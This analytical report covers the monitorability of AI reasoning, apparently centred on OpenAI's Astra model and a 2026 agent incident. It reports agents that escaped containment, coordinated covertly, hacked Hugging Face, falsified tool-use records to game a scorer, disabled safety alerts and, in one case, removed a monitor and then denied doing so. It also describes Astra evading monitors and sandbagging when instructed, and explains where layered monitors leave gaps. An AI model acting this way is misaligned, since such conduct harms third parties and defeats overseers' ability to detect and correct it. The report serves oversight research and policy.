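CoT-Control measures how well a model follows a user's instructions to control its reasoning. A model that hid its misbehaviour would do so without being asked, and probably against its developer's wishes. A low score doesn't prove that a model can't hide anything. Nishimura-Gasparian notes that a model might control its reasoning for its own purposes even if instructions don't bring out that ability.

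OpenAI tested Astra's inclination to evade a monitor separately from its ability to do so, by changing what it told Astra about the monitor. In one test, the researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system, so the misbehaviour was not in doubt. When they didn't mention a monitor, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When they mentioned the monitor but didn't ask Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. GPT-6 Sol, which had a lower control score, showed neither the inclination nor the ability to evade the monitor in this test.

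In another test, the researchers told Astra to deliberately do badly on multiple-choice questions. Knowing about the monitor made little difference this time. But when they explicitly told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was good at evading the monitor in both tests, but it did so without being told to in only one, and nobody has explained why.

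Astra can leave out reasoning that it doesn't need to write down, but there's no sign that it can disguise necessary reasoning as something innocent. OpenAI gave Astra difficult mathematics problems to solve secretly during programming work, choosing ones that it couldn't solve without written reasoning. Astra solved them, but a monitor that could read its reasoning and actions detected this every time. Astra's control over what its reasoning reveals therefore matters most for misbehaviour simple enough to plan without written reasoning.

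These tests don't measure how often Astra hides anything in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the findings about evasion as "largely based on adversarial evaluations", and even the test that included no request to hide anything began with an order to misbehave. The AI Security Institute didn't have time to test Astra's monitorability on agent tasks and makes no claim about how monitorable the model is overall.

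The simulation of coding work was closer to ordinary use, but it doesn't show what share of serious misbehaviour was flagged. Its 34 serious flags could be 85% of 40 real cases or half of 68. To estimate the share, OpenAI could have people or other monitors examine a random sample of Astra's actions without relying on its reasoning. If there were 68 cases in the 54,218 tasks, they would have to check about 8,000 tasks to find ten. They would also miss any misbehaviour that looks like an honest mistake, such as doing badly on purpose, because the written reasoning is often the only evidence of intent.

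## Would less readable reasoning mean less control?

A developer that learns little from a model's chain of thought can still review the model's actions, examine its activations and restrict what it can access. How much control the developer loses depends on how well those methods substitute for readable reasoning. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful case because outside investigators had both the agents' actions and reasoning, and could compare what they learned from each.

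### What the Hugging Face agents wrote

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant its agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

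Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted, and on about 1,300 transcripts that include their raw chains of thought. In the messages, agents assigned each other work, passed on stolen credentials and compared ways to cheat, so an investigator without access to their reasoning could still have worked out that they had coordinated the attack. The reasoning is most useful for understanding why they did it.

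METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, though from the outside the attack looks like an attempt to steal the answers. An AI-run analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The analysis classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

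The agents were mistaken about the scorer. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks, and submitting those flags would have earned them full marks. They didn't submit them because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a second model would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist. Anyone who saw only the break-ins would find this behavior very puzzling.

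The reasoning also changes how to interpret the falsified records. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked tool use. In the cases METR saw, the agents always wrote about tricking the automated scorer. They rarely wrote about avoiding detection by people, and the clearest examples of that concerned Hugging Face and other targets of their hacking. Without the reasoning, one would suspect the agents of trying to deceive the people in charge of them. A developer that wants to stop agents from fooling a scorer might start by removing impossible tasks, but that would do little about agents that want to escape human oversight.

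Many agents also knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. In a log of actions, that agent would look the same as one that had never noticed the attack. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did so. Some wrote that it wasn't their task and others that they had no way to do it. Without the reasoning, investigators would not have known that these agents had considered alerting someone, or why they didn't.

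The agents made little apparent effort to falsify their chains of thought, even though a scorer with access to their full transcripts could have read those too. METR isn't sure why, but one of its guesses is that the agents had learned to disregard the possibility of scorers reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. If so, not training on the reasoning kept it fairly candid while the agents were corrupting another record. But the agents may instead have known from what they had read that such scorers don't usually look at reasoning.

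### How far the evidence goes

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. About 5% of the attackers ran on the same model, and the rest were copies of an unreleased research model. METR found that the AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and it couldn't rule out that they had lied. The analysts may have missed things, and the attackers may have had motives they never wrote down. The conclusion that agents rarely planned to deceive people, which depends on not finding such plans, is therefore weaker than the conclusion that they knew they were out of bounds, which direct quotations support.

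Readable reasoning also helps only people who have access to it. OpenAI let the investigators publish thirty raw snippets and had them paraphrase others. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's own report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to establish how an agent's reasoning evolved and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Independent researchers would need deep access to the company's records to do that.

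The agents' readable reasoning didn't prevent the attack, because OpenAI wasn't running its misalignment monitors on these evaluations. OpenAI also failed to act on other warnings. A security tool had raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The incident is therefore good evidence that readable reasoning helps people investigate and correct misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence that losing it would have made detection harder, since nobody was using it for detection.

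### What actions show

A monitor that reviews actions works best when the action is plainly wrong. If an agent is running code on another company's servers, people don't need to know why before stopping it. In Baker's coding experiment, even the monitor that couldn't see the model's reasoning caught more than half of the cheating.

Review works worst when a harmful act looks routine. One of the Hugging Face agents submitted a malicious change to the company's code and described it as temporary network diagnostics. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode had the agent's whole transcript and still failed to make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. So a poor reviewer can miss the harm even with the reasoning available, and removing the reasoning would make the job even harder.

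Two incidents in October 2026 show that an AI agent's actions can reveal little about its motive. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app and interpreted this as applying to the alerts. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. Both actions could result from following instructions too eagerly or from a tendency to avoid being watched.

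In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI said both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had interpreted ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI presumably learned this from the agents' reasoning, which narrowed the possible explanations. But it still had no explanation that satisfied it, and it was testing whether its models look for reasons to justify avoiding oversight. If they do, the justifications they write are a symptom of the problem and can't be trusted to explain their behavior.

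### Probes and interpretability

A probe is a classifier that reads a model's activations. It doesn't need the model to write anything, so it can in principle detect a plan that never appears in the chain of thought. It also takes little enough compute to run on a large amount of activity. But a probe gives only a score for a pattern that its developers thought to look for. A high score might mean that the model is planning a deception or that it is processing a novel about one, and somebody has to read the surrounding text to find out which.

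Interpretability research aims to recover what a model is thinking, as well as signs that something may be wrong. Anthropic's July 2026 work on verbalizable representations concerns internal states that can correspond to words. A reliable way to read these states would be the closest replacement for a chain of thought, because an investigator could learn what a model had in mind when it acted, even if it had written nothing. But someone would have to check that the states had been translated into words correctly. For now, researchers often do this by comparing the translation with what the model writes or does, and that comparison becomes less useful as the writing becomes less informative.

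In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute concluded that emerging techniques weren't yet mature enough to make up for the decline it expected in current ones.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI described how its monitoring system combines these kinds of evidence. The fullest account is in Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026). Probes first scan an agent's activity, and OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. It is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends an AI reviewer a random 5% of what they don't flag. The reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had. If the case goes further, an investigating agent can read the monitored agent's whole history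 and run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive work, another stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. This comparison matters because a transcript can be wrong, as the faked tool use in July showed.

The word "layered" suggests that one layer will catch what another misses, but the first two layers work in sequence. Suppose the probes flag a share *p* of bad runs and the reviewer recognises a share *r* of the bad runs it sees. Counting the random sample, the two layers together catch

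$$r\,\big[p + 0.05(1-p)\big].$$

If *p* and *r* are both 90%, the probes and the reviewer together catch about 81%. If less informative reasoning cuts *r* to 50%, they catch about 45%, and even perfect probes couldn't raise the total above 50%. In this arrangement, the probes reduce the reviewer's work but can't replace its judgement. How far *r* would fall depends on how much the reviewer can learn from actions alone.

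The random sample is more helpful against misbehaviour that goes on for a long time. If the probes overlook an agent's activity on 14 separate occasions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 51\%.$$

For a single brief act, it is 5%.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. The monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first got out of their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have left its staff enough time to intervene, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

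OpenAI tested its own system on a case it already knew, which had prompted it to expand the system. Diario TI notes that OpenAI has published no independent validation of the result. The recorded agents couldn't react to the new monitors. They had mostly written openly about what they were doing, so the replay can't show how the system would cope with agents whose reasoning was uninformative. Replaying the same records without the chain of thought would be more useful here. If the alert still came after 30 minutes, that would suggest actions and probes were enough to detect an attack as conspicuous as this one.

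A real incident in September is better evidence. During training, a model used a flaw in its network settings to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused frontier training for 11 days. This shows that the system can catch an incident nobody had chosen in advance, but one success doesn't show how many incidents it missed.

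The system also now covers much more than it did in July. OpenAI says it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, along with all internal use of its coding agent, Codex. That fixes the most obvious failure in the Hugging Face case. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses.

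### Keeping agents contained

Containment doesn't depend on understanding a model. An agent with no route to the internet can't attack another company over it, whatever the agent's reasoning. That makes containment the most natural replacement for readable reasoning, at least during training and testing.

Its record in 2026 was poor. On 26 June, agents obtained full administrator access to OpenAI's shared software store. After their activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, worked to fix the vulnerability and switched to a clean copy of the store. It let the tests restart on 7 July. Within a day, agents were exchanging messages through the new copy, and by 13 July some of them had administrator credentials again.

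OpenAI has since rebuilt these environments so that agents can do more of their work offline, and then had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) reports that the models still found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. It is much better for a company to find such flaws itself, but finding more with each search suggests that some remain. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

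Containment is also of limited use once a model is deployed. An agent that edits code, reads email or manages a server for a customer can misuse the access it needs for the job. Strict access limits can cap the damage, but they can't show whether the agent honestly used the access it was given.

### Whether the safeguards fail together

Every method considered so far has gaps, and a developer that combines several hopes that their gaps don't coincide. Suppose three safeguards each miss 20% of serious incidents. If their failures are unrelated, the share that gets past all three is

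$$0.2^3 = 0.8\%.$$

Now suppose that 5% of incidents are of a kind that all three miss, and that their other failures are unrelated. Each safeguard still misses 20% overall, but together they miss

$$0.05 + 0.95\left(\frac{0.15}{0.95}\right)^3 \approx 5.4\%,$$

nearly seven times as many. A developer that tested each safeguard separately would get the same results in both cases and could easily believe it was in the safer one.

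*Loss of Oversight*, the AI Security Institute's report of May 2026, gives reasons to worry about such shared weaknesses. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit groups, and reviewed the research on five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its activations and circuits, the design of its memory, and training that teaches it to be honest. For each, they identified the properties that oversight relies on and how those properties could degrade. They concluded that the properties supporting current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes effectively. They based this judgement on interviews and existing research, so we can't use it to predict how fast the properties will erode or how closely the losses will coincide.

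Some likely causes would weaken several sources of evidence at once. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better during the test, write its reasoning more carefully and answer questions about its own conduct less candidly, which would weaken evidence from behaviour, reasoning and honesty training. A design that let a model carry its thoughts forward as numbers would remove text from both its reasoning and its memory. Researchers could still use probes, but they would have less text to help them interpret the signals.

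Skill at hacking is another shared cause, and the Hugging Face incident illustrates it best. The agents used that skill both to get around containment and to falsify records of their actions. METR also warns that the administrator access they later gained at OpenAI would probably have let them edit or delete messages that investigators relied on, though METR found no sign that they did. Agents that can take over a computer system may also be able to reach the monitor running on it.

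Using AI models as monitors could create another shared weakness. In August OpenAI said it expected models to drive most security work soon, which would let its safeguards grow stronger as models improve. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts because there were far too many for people to read. But a monitor from the same family as the agents it watches may share their blind spots or their tendency to cooperate with other agents. Adding more such monitors would help less if they all made the same mistakes.

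The safeguards are partly independent, though. Better hacking doesn't obviously help a model hide a pattern in its activations, and better silent reasoning doesn't give it a network connection it lacks. Network logs kept outside an agent's reach can expose a false transcript even if the agent never writes a suspicious word. The more realistic worry is that the remaining methods overlap more than they seem to, so losing one would weaken oversight more than separate tests of each would suggest. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight relies on, preserve those properties by design, and invest in newer methods as fallbacks.

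### Whether a better-aligned model needs less watching

Developers could compensate for less readable reasoning by making misbehaviour rarer. OpenAI relies on alignment as well as monitoring and security, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company is adding controls during reinforcement learning to discourage deception and attempts to get around its safeguards. If these controls work well enough, a developer's models could become somewhat harder to monitor and still be safer overall. Astra's system card describes a model that is harder to monitor than its predecessor but seems to behave better.

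Suppose an older model misbehaves in 100 of a million tasks and its monitor catches 90 of those cases. A newer model misbehaves in only 20, but its monitor catches just half of them. On these figures, the newer model is clearly preferable, because it misbehaves far less often and each model leaves 10 cases undetected.

| Model | Cases of misbehaviour | Flagged | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 100 | 90 | 10 |
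| Better behaved and harder to read | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| No better behaved and much harder to read | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The developer sees only the flags. Ten flags could come from the well-behaved model in the second row or the badly behaved one in the third, which has 80 more undetected cases. To tell the two models apart, the developer needs to know how much its monitor misses. Alignment therefore can't fully replace monitoring, because the developer uses monitoring to find out how well the alignment worked.

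Tests that judge only actions, such as OpenAI's decoy systems, partly avoid this problem. But a model that recognises a test without showing it would score as well as one that behaves well everywhere.

The Hugging Face agents also show how uneven alignment can be. One of them found email credentials on a system that agents had hacked, and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to request access. It asked the other agents for permission, and one vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get past security. The first agent complied. About a day later, most of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A test of whether they would manipulate people might have given a reassuring result without showing whether they would hack.

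Low average rates of misbehaviour can also mislead because copies of a model can misbehave together. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Each could see that others were taking part, and some gave this as a reason to continue. A rate measured on agents working alone wouldn't have predicted that, so a developer that relies on alignment to reduce its need for monitoring also has to know how the model behaves alongside other agents.

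## Will developers keep reasoning readable when it costs them?

In OpenAI's experiments, the monitorability tax (what a developer gives up to keep reasoning readable) was small. But even a small sacrifice can lose a company customers if its rivals don't make it too, so each developer has to consider what the others will do.

### A dilemma for two developers

Suppose two companies, A and B, each earn 10 units a year from models with readable reasoning. Either can earn an extra 3 by switching to a cheaper design that does more of its reasoning in activations. Switching also makes a serious incident more likely, and an incident would hurt both companies, because regulators and customers would probably turn against the whole industry. Suppose each switch costs each company 2 in expected losses.

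| | B stays readable | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 8, B earns 11 |
| A switches | A earns 11, B earns 8 | A earns 9, B earns 9 |

A earns more by switching whether B stays readable (11 against 10) or switches (9 against 8). B faces the same payoffs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both switch and earn 9, although each would earn 10 if both stayed readable.

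The problem gets worse with more companies. If there are *n* of them, and a switch earns the company that makes it *g* but costs every company *c*, the dilemma arises whenever

$$c < g < nc.$$

Any single company then gains by switching, but all of them lose if they all switch. With five companies and the same figures as before, each would gain 3 from its own switch and lose 10 once all five had switched.

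People who think the danger is overstated believe, in effect, that *c* is small. If each switch cost only 1 and both companies switched, each would earn 10 + 3 − 2 = 11, and neither would have a reason to hold back. But *c* includes only the companies' own losses. If an incident mostly harmed other people, both companies might be content with unreadable models, and a voluntary agreement between them would be unlikely to help.

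### Reasons to stay readable anyway

The dilemma also disappears if the new design isn't worthwhile. According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, researchers have put a lot of work into models that reason in long opaque chains, but none of these models works at scale. The post also gives the counterargument that, in the limit, such reasoning is strictly more powerful than reasoning in text. Looping a few layers is a much smaller change, and Astra suggests that it is already worthwhile.

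Readable reasoning is also useful to the developer. OpenAI used it to find flaws in its training tasks and to investigate the Hugging Face attack. If finding such faults is worth 1.5 units a year to A, then A gains only 1.5 from switching, less than the 2 it loses through added risk. A then keeps its reasoning readable whatever B does. But this benefit shrinks if models put less of their thinking into the text for other reasons.

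Customers could demand readable reasoning, but they would struggle to check whether they were getting it. OpenAI hides the raw chain of thought from users, so its customers would have to rely on the scores the company publishes.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks companies can also be drawn into a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real", and that his approach works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. Readable reasoning could become one of these practices, but the evidence for his approach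 is his account of his own company. Anthropic was less optimistic in the filing for its stock market listing, where it warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports.

Some developers may be willing to keep their models' reasoning readable as long as their rivals do, but not if it means falling far behind. Their choices would then depend on what they believe about each other, and a false rumour that one had stopped could lead others to stop too. Pachocki had this worry in September, when he disputed the first report on Astra and warned against starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. An agreement could persuade such companies to keep reasoning readable, provided each could tell whether the others were complying.

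### Promising a design or promising a result

The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief is the closest thing the industry has to a shared norm. The Forum recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequences of reasoning, until interpretability can provide similar insight, and that they avoid training the chain of thought to "look nice". Both recommendations begin with "all else equal", so they are weakest when a less readable design is cheaper or better, which is when they matter most because developers are tempted to choose that design.

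The Forum suggests that a developer might turn down a change that slightly improved a model but made its reasoning much less legible. But it adds that other considerations may override its advice. For example, future research might support using process supervision even if that made models harder to monitor. The brief doesn't bind any company. Outsiders could check whether developers follow part of it if developers ran standard monitorability tests and published the results, which the Forum asks them to do "as appropriate".

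A firmer commitment could restrict either how developers build a model or what the finished model can do. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher giving his own view, proposed the second kind of restriction in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. Companies would agree to use a model internally only if it couldn't carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after testers had tried hard to bring out that ability. The monitor could use any interpretability technique the company uses in practice. A company whose model failed could improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor. Hubinger thinks people on both sides should be able to accept this, since a company could go ahead with latent reasoning if it showed that new tools made it easy to monitor.

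A reply in the same discussion argues that companies should promise not to build such models at all. By the time a company can run Hubinger's test, it has spent heavily on the model and badly wants to use it. Its staff would argue over whether the testers had tried hard enough, or whether a little fine-tuning had fixed the problem, and the company would lean towards deployment. Going back to an older architecture would mean repeating the training run. The test would also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know to look for.

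According to the reply, the harm might also be too small to measure at first. Suppose an ordinary model can silently solve problems that take a person 20 minutes, and that this horizon doubles every year. A model with a new design starts at the same horizon, but its horizon doubles every six months. After six months the horizons are about 28 and 40 minutes, a gap well within the uncertainty of the published estimates for Astra. After two years they are 80 minutes and more than five hours. By then the company has built several models on the new design and may find it very hard to give up.

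Another comment in the discussion makes the opposite point about timing, that a new design is easier to stop once there is clear evidence of harm than on suspicion. That seems right when the evidence comes quickly, but if it comes slowly, as in the example, a company that waits for it may stop too late.

The two kinds of promise also cover different dangers. A limit on architecture can be precise, because hidden computation that keeps growing as a model reasons has a mathematical definition. But it would not address training pressure or better pretraining, which OpenAI's November study linked to stronger silent reasoning. Hubinger's test would cover all of these, but people would argue over every result. The reply therefore suggests combining the two, or having companies publish a wide range of monitorability results that outsiders have checked, without requiring a passing score.

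### Redwood's plan for outside reports

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to disclose what they are building and how it affects monitorability, but doesn't ask them to ban any design. It was published nine days after the first report on Astra.

Companies would work with outside evaluators to report their models' opaque serial depth, meaning how much hidden computation each design allows. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. Redwood wants prototypes included partly because dropping a bad design costs a company much less at that stage. Companies could express each model's depth as a multiple of a published open model's, calculated in the same way, to make the figures easier to interpret.

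Measuring depth would miss some ways groups of agents could hide information. For example, one agent might pass stored activations to another, which could let them communicate in a form people can't read while adding little depth. So Redwood Research also wants companies to describe in general terms how their agents communicate and whether they share memories as activations.

Another possible measure compares silent reasoning with overall ability. Suppose that in past models, a 10-point gain on a general capability index usually came with a 5-point gain on tests taken without written reasoning. If a new architecture brought the same 10-point gain overall but a 12-point gain on those tests, it would be improving silent reasoning far more than general progress normally does. This comparison requires access to the model and a good set of tests, but no knowledge of the architecture.

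Redwood also proposes that companies publish their evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months and whenever a new method greatly increases depth. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public, leaving out trade secrets where necessary. Some of these experiments would give a model an ordinary task and a forbidden side task, then measure how often a monitor that reads the reasoning stops it from completing the side task undetected. Others would examine real misbehaviour to identify which large steps in the model's planning never appeared in the text.

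Finally, each company would publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would persuade it that one of them is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood would also like to know roughly what share of research computing power and staff goes into such designs, so that the debate can begin before a company depends on one. Redwood can't require any of this, and a company could later change its policy. But publishing the policy would let anyone compare it with what the company went on to do.

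### What the companies say they do

OpenAI's most specific practice is a rule that the automated graders that score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning don't see the chain of thought. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process", and "strived" is accurate, since OpenAI's own checks found graders that had seen the reasoning by mistake. The company can change the rule whenever it likes. Agents also now mix their reasoning with supervised messages and tool use, so grading could comply with the rule and still put pressure on much of what an agent writes.

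Anthropic says it doesn't generally reward reasoning for looking a particular way. This is also a voluntary training practice, and Anthropic's own accidents show that it is hard to follow. Staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken positions on latent reasoning as individuals. Several signed the 2025 position paper in which Korbak and colleagues ask developers to "consider the impact of development decisions" on monitorability, but a company could do that and still adopt an opaque design. Google DeepMind's researchers also developed the depth measure that Redwood wants companies to report. None of this commits either company to keeping the depth of its models low.

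### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the position paper, later joined OpenAI, where their co-author Jasmine Wang also worked on safety. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, Greenblatt drafted a proposal in the summer of 2026 that companies should avoid opaque designs. Balesni sent a link to it to a group of about two dozen colleagues that included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal for an agreement between companies. He says he showed it to Greenblatt with the company's secrets removed, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

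After The Information reported on Astra's architecture, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three. They deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source.

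The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says it told him he had talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang says it cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting and which she had asked it to remove. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

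On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to let outside auditors in, as it had promised, and to clarify how employees may work with such groups. According to Understanding AI, they also wrote that OpenAI and other frontier companies "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability" as long as the companies rely on monitorability for safety.

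OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It didn't say what the further breach was, so outsiders have no good way to decide between the two accounts. OpenAI also agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", but this falls short of agreeing to the halt. The researchers want companies to hold back for as long as they depend on monitoring, while OpenAI didn't specify what the commitment would say or what OpenAI would do before others joined it.

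### Letting assessors in

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

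Apollo's part is the most relevant to readable reasoning. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will spend four months testing claims that include "Training did not incentivize subversion" and "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable". Apollo will also have records of interventions in training. It should be able to check how OpenAI treats the chain of thought better than outsiders can from OpenAI's publications.

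OpenAI keeps considerable control over the assessment process. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

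Apollo has some protection against a company that wants to hide bad news. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would at least know that something was missing.

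### Checking a design without revealing it

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October, is broader in some ways. METR's staff get "employee-like access", including office space and internal tools, and Anthropic has told its employees to share information with them. But Anthropic excluded some categories of information, including "model architectures", because it considers the risk of leaks too high. An outsider would need to see the architecture to confirm that a model doesn't reason at length in its activations.

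Anthropic's caution is understandable. If a looped or recurrent design makes a model cheaper to run, rivals would gain a lot from knowing how it works, and assessors work with several companies. Even a summary can reveal that the approach works at scale, if it shows that one company's model has much greater depth than its competitors' models. Those competitors might then start building it themselves.

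Redwood Research accepts that its reports would reveal some intellectual property but thinks the benefit to the public is worth it. To limit what they reveal, it suggests that evaluators verify a company's figures without seeing the design, by interviewing staff and giving them a way to report false statements. That could work, since many engineers would know if a published depth was badly wrong, but they would have to feel safe talking to outsiders. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that his former colleagues are now afraid to. Apollo must also involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches it, which would defeat the purpose of a confidential channel.

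Tests of silent reasoning avoid most of this because an evaluator needs only the model. They could have detected Astra's jump without anyone seeing its layers. But the evaluator still needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model, and a test can't show how much deeper the company could run the same design next year.

A law could require companies to show their designs to an auditor who is bound to secrecy. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce, and Amodei has proposed legislation that includes embedded evaluators. Legal duties would make it harder for a company to refuse, but they wouldn't make its secrets less valuable. A company that had found a much deeper and more profitable design would have far more to lose from an audit than one with an ordinary transformer, and its design is the one outsiders would most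 need to examine.
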